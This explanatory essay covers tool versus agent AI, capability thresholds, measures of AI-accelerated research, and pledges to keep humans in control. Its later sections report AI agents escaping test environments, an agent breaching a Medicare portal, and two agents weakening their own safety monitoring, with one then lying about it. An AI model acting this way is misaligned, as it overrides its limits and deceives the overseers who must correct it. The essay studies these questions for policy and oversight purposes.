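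Suppose someone asks a powerful AI to prevent human suffering, and it finds that either killing everyone or curing every disease would work. An agent might kill everyone, whereas a tool would list both plans and a person would reject the first.

By this definition, the hospital's antibiotic program is only partly a tool, because it names one drug without the alternatives or their likely results. The Dutch bar chart fits the definition better.

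The difficulty is that a plan has countless consequences, and the system has to select the few that go in its summary. A list of drugs and cure rates would not help a patient whose allergy the program never considered. The Singularity Institute had already discussed "oracles", AI systems that only answer questions. Karnofsky thought of oracles as agents locked in a box, whereas a tool had no goal that anyone needed to contain. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the institute, still classed tool AI as a "planning Oracle" in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’*. Whether the system is called a tool or an oracle, a person can reject a bad plan only if the summary shows what is bad about it.

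Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, and his co-authors revived the idea in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). Their "Scientist AI" would explain and predict without pursuing goals. It would help researchers, check the actions that other AI systems propose, and help people build more powerful AI safely. To keep it from becoming an agent, they would train it toward an objective that does not depend on its effects in the world. They might also restrict it to counterfactual questions, such as what would happen if nobody read the answer, so that it would have no incentive to slant the answer.

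In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who directs the Future of Life Institute, proposed much stricter liability for developers of systems that combine high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence. He saw the danger in this combination and argued for building systems that lack at least one of the three. Such a rule would give developers a motive to understate their systems' autonomy, just as vendors have a motive to call a prescribing program assistive.

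### Why tools become agents

Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous writer, argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that tool AI would lose out to agent AI. Requiring a person to approve each step slows the system down, so users will want to remove that requirement. A system that acts can also choose what to look up and which experiments to try, so it becomes more intelligent than one that only answers questions. Competition will favor those who let AI act.

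The first premise has held up well in software. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) describes how the company's staff kept using ChatGPT by default for some months after the release of Codex, its coding agent, and later moved toward delegating long tasks. OpenAI sells Codex, so it has an interest in this story, but its research records also show how far the shift went. By mid-August 2026, agents in its research organization were running for 3.1 workdays for every workday of human labor, according to *Research acceleration* (2026).

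Users who delegated most steps still handled a few themselves. In the six months before that post, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

The premise about intelligence is harder to test. One objection is that most of a model's ability comes from learning to predict a huge, fixed collection of data, which requires no action. On this view, an agent is a very capable tool with a small addition. That helps anyone who wants to build tool AI, but it also makes the tool easy to turn into an agent. Karnofsky's two definitions differ only in the last step, carrying out what the model suggests, and a programmer can add that step with a short loop.

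*Aren't AIs just tools?*, a web page accompanying a book on the danger of superintelligent AI, says companies are trying to make AI agentic because customers want it. It adds that training a system to be more effective tends to make it more driven, whether or not its engineers intend this. Its example is OpenAI's o1 model, which broke out of its test environment to fix a broken test.

But rules can slow the market, as the phases of Utah's prescription pilot do. Aguirre was proposing regulation, so the success of agents in an unregulated market doesn't refute him, though it does show the market pressure a regulator would face. In August, OpenAI restricted work on Astra, then its most capable class of model, after early evidence of dangerous hacking abilities. The computing power it devoted to one kind of training for Astra fell by 59.2% in a week, while the amount for other models rose by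 17.2%, making up about 85% of the difference. Those figures imply that Astra had been using about a quarter of the total and that the total fell by only about 2%, so the restriction mostly shifted the work to other models.

### When the help is the hazard

Companies that build the most capable models publish safety frameworks that set the capability levels at which stronger safeguards must apply. For biological weapons, the thresholds concern uplift, which is how much more a person can do with access to an AI system. When OpenAI released an agent for ChatGPT in 2025, it applied its safeguards for "High" biological capability as a precaution, although it lacked definitive evidence that the model "could meaningfully help a novice to create severe biological harm". That year Google looked for scenarios in which its Gemini 3 Pro model might give attackers "meaningful uplift" and so increase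 the expected harm.

To illustrate such an estimate with invented numbers, suppose that 500 people try to make a biological weapon, that each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of succeeding, and that each success would kill 100,000 people. The expected number of deaths is 500. If a model raises each person's chance to 5 in 100,000, the expected number rises to 2,500, so the uplift adds 2,000 expected deaths. Google cautions that its real estimates are highly uncertain because there is so little historical data.

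Each of the 500 attackers is a human in the loop. He sets the goal, judges the advice and does the work, so the model augments him in the same sense that a good clinical tool augments a doctor. The FDA's exemption treats the person who decides as a safeguard, but here that person is the danger, and a tool that explains its reasoning and lists alternatives would teach him more than one that doesn't. Tool AI protects people against a system's own actions, but it doesn't reduce the risk from people who use the system to do harm.

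For hacking, uplift and automation are hard to separate. Google's framework describes its cyber threshold as uplift, while OpenAI's 2025 framework also covers whether a model can automate an attack from end to end. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026) that both models took over its hardest simulated company network unaided in every completed run. The institute had turned off the models' safeguards, no one was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. A novice with such a model would only need to ask it to carry out an attack, so the uplift would be as large as the model's own ability.

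Thresholds for AI research measure how much AI speeds up the development of its successors. Buntz (2025), in *OpenAI framework*, reported that OpenAI warned in its 2025 framework of a "major acceleration in the rate of AI R&D" from systems that improve themselves. The lower threshold was a model that helped every researcher as much as a capable mid-career engineer would. The higher one was full automation, and one sign of that was a new generation of models arriving in a fifth of the time that the same progress took in 2024, sustained for several months. Safeguards are required at the lower threshold, which describes augmentation, as well as at the higher one, which describes automation, so a company can't avoid this part of its framework by describing its agents as assistants.

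### What the research figures count

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have each released, or allowed the release of, some measure of how much of their research is now done by AI. The measures use different units, so they can seem to conflict when they don't.

EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports OpenAI's November figures. In October, agents working without human help finished 46% of the tasks estimated to take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. Success rates ranged from 79% for watching training runs for problems to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

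Google DeepMind's figure sounds more modest, with about 88% of code changes still needing a person to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026). But Google had said in April that AI generated 75% of its new code, subject to engineers' approval, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026).

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. It also estimated that AI's own contribution probably explains most of the increase (summarized in Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*).

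| Measure | Figure | What it counts | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | 3.1 agent workdays per human workday | Hours that agents ran | Whether the work was useful |
| OpenAI, October | 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks | Tasks that researchers handed over | Tasks they kept for themselves |
| Google, April | 75% of new code | Code that AI generated and engineers approved | How closely the engineers read it |
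| Google DeepMind, October | 88% of code changes | Changes that a person steered or contributed to | How long the person spent |
| METR on Anthropic, October | About 2 times | Speed of progress | How people and AI divided the work |

Journalists sometimes confuse the two columns. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, described the first figure as three days of "research output", but OpenAI had measured running time, which counts an agent's eight hours of failure as a full workday. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* more carefully describes the figure as the amount of work OpenAI gives to agents, not the number of researchers they could replace.

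The 46% success rate depends on what researchers choose to delegate. At that rate, agents finish about 18 of every 100 tasks alone if researchers delegate 40, and about 37 if they delegate 80. If researchers delegated harder tasks, the rate could fall even while agents did more of the research. OpenAI acknowledges that the mix of tasks may have changed since March, so the doubling doesn't reliably show how much agents improved. It also found that high-level planning made up a tiny part of what its agents produced, and wrote in its September post that people still set the priorities and decide which systems to release.

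The 88% is the figure most likely to reassure, and it shouldn't reassure much. Suppose a code change used to take an engineer ten hours, and now an agent writes it in minutes while she spends one hour directing and checking it. She has steered every change, so human involvement is 100%, but she gets through ten times as many. In general, if people still have to spend a fraction *h* of the original time, the fastest possible speedup is

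1 / *h*

Research could speed up fivefold, the pace in OpenAI's higher threshold, while people still do a fifth of the original work. Research also has to wait for computing power and for experiments to finish, which is one reason it has not sped up that much.

The same arithmetic may explain an apparent contradiction at Google. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), from October, found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". In late November, DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build its successors, a major factor in the lab's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). AI may have helped with many steps without speeding up the slowest ones, but outsiders can't tell whether that is the explanation, whether the situation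 changed in those six weeks, or whether Kavukcuoglu, who was promoting new models, described AI's contribution more generously than the safety report did.

Outsiders also lack key evidence about Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep it from other AI developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe the kinds of evidence that were missing, which is more than the public gets when a company assesses itself.

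### Promises to keep people in control

In September 2026 Microsoft drafted a code of conduct for its own models that ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. According to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*, a model must accept shutdown, and must fail at a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, and planned to use a revised version to guide development from 2027.

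Two of these rules are easy to test. An evaluator could interrupt a model during each of 3,000 tasks and count how often it carries on. If it stops every time, the true failure rate is probably below 0.1%, since the usual upper limit when a test finds no failures is about three divided by the number of trials. That would be a good result for a hospital's program, but a model that performs a million tasks a day could still fail as many as 1,000 times daily. An evaluator could also set tasks that no one can complete without breaking a rule, and count the models that break it. Both tests assume that a model doesn't change its behavior when it recognizes a test.

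The ranking is harder to check because human control and finishing the task conflict only in some situations. A company that chooses which situations to test can choose easy ones.

In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, November 2026), the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

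Outsiders could verify the parts on disclosure and independent checks. Governments could compare the incidents a company reports with those its victims report, and ask whether evaluators saw what they needed and published what they found. METR's redacted assessment would be a useful first case. Outsiders can't verify "always keep control" until the countries define it. A definition could cover who has the power to stop a system, how quickly they can do it, and whether anyone has tried. Without one, a government could count a country's AI as under control because an official signs off on it, as Cigna's doctors did.

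Companies' own assurances tend to have the same gap. In *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*, Faisal (2026) reports Kavukcuoglu's promise that Google will never fully drop human oversight, which Google could keep with a single human approval a year. OpenAI has made a more specific promise to slow or stop work on systems it can't make safe enough, and it has acted on this at least once. After an incident in July involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI paused one kind of training on its newest models for two weeks and published a chart of the computing power involved. The chart is good evidence that something happened, but only OpenAI has the data behind it.

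### Incidents that no user chose

By mid-October 2026 OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (October 2026). In June one of these agents breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, but the Australian government learned of it only in September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026).

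A hospital can blame the doctor who clicked the accept button. The Medicare breach had no such person, because OpenAI reported it as misbehavior by its agent rather than misuse by a customer. The government directed its complaint at OpenAI. In November, California sued the company over at least 80 incidents in which agents escaped their testing environments, and asked for a court order requiring safeguards (EconoTimes). Participants in Carro and Lagnado's experiments could blame the AI itself, but governments can't sanction an AI, so they have pursued its maker. California also no longer lets a company argue in its defense that its AI acted autonomously.

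Neither response amounts to liability yet. A prime minister's rebuke does some damage to a company's reputation, and no court has ruled on California's claims. Holding a company responsible also does little to identify who inside it should have acted. Dozens of people may have chosen the training, permissions or monitoring of the agent that entered the Medicare portal, and the public doesn't know any of their names. Loi and Spielkamp's worry about organizations that spread responsibility over many people applies more strongly here than in the hospital.

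On October 20 OpenAI described two agents that had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. One then falsely denied it. OpenAI thought the behavior might be "benign" over-persistence but said it had no satisfying explanation, according to ABC News in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (October 2026). The company could have used the staff who gave the instructions as a moral crumple zone, blaming them for careless wording. Its reported account focused on the agents instead. A customer whose agent did the same thing might be more likely to get the blame, since the vendor can point out that the customer was in charge of the assistant.

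### Is "agent" the right word?

Some critics argue that calling a program an agent or a collaborator credits it with aims and judgment it doesn't have, and suggests that it could carry part of the blame. Shneiderman raised a similar objection to "intelligent, autonomous agents" in 1997. The language has since grown warmer. In a January report from OpenAI (2026), Kevin Weil, who leads its science division, described researchers using AI as a "scientific collaborator". Unlike a human collaborator, the software can't defend the work, lose a reputation over it or refuse to sign it in any way that a journal or a court could act on.

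The objection is right about "collaborator", which describes people who share responsibility for a result. It is weaker against "agent", because Karnofsky's definition requires only that a system calculate an action and carry it out, which a program can do without beliefs, wishes or any understanding of Medicare. Engineers need a word that separates such systems from those that only suggest actions, because the difference determines whether anyone can review an action before it happens.

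The word "agent" also doesn't always help the company. If the public reacts to incidents as participants did in the study of AI-generated art, "agent" would direct attention to OpenAI, while "tool" would prompt people to ask who had been using it, which is the wrong question for the Medicare breach. A headline such as "OpenAI's software broke into a government portal" avoids both words and names the company that could have prevented the breach.
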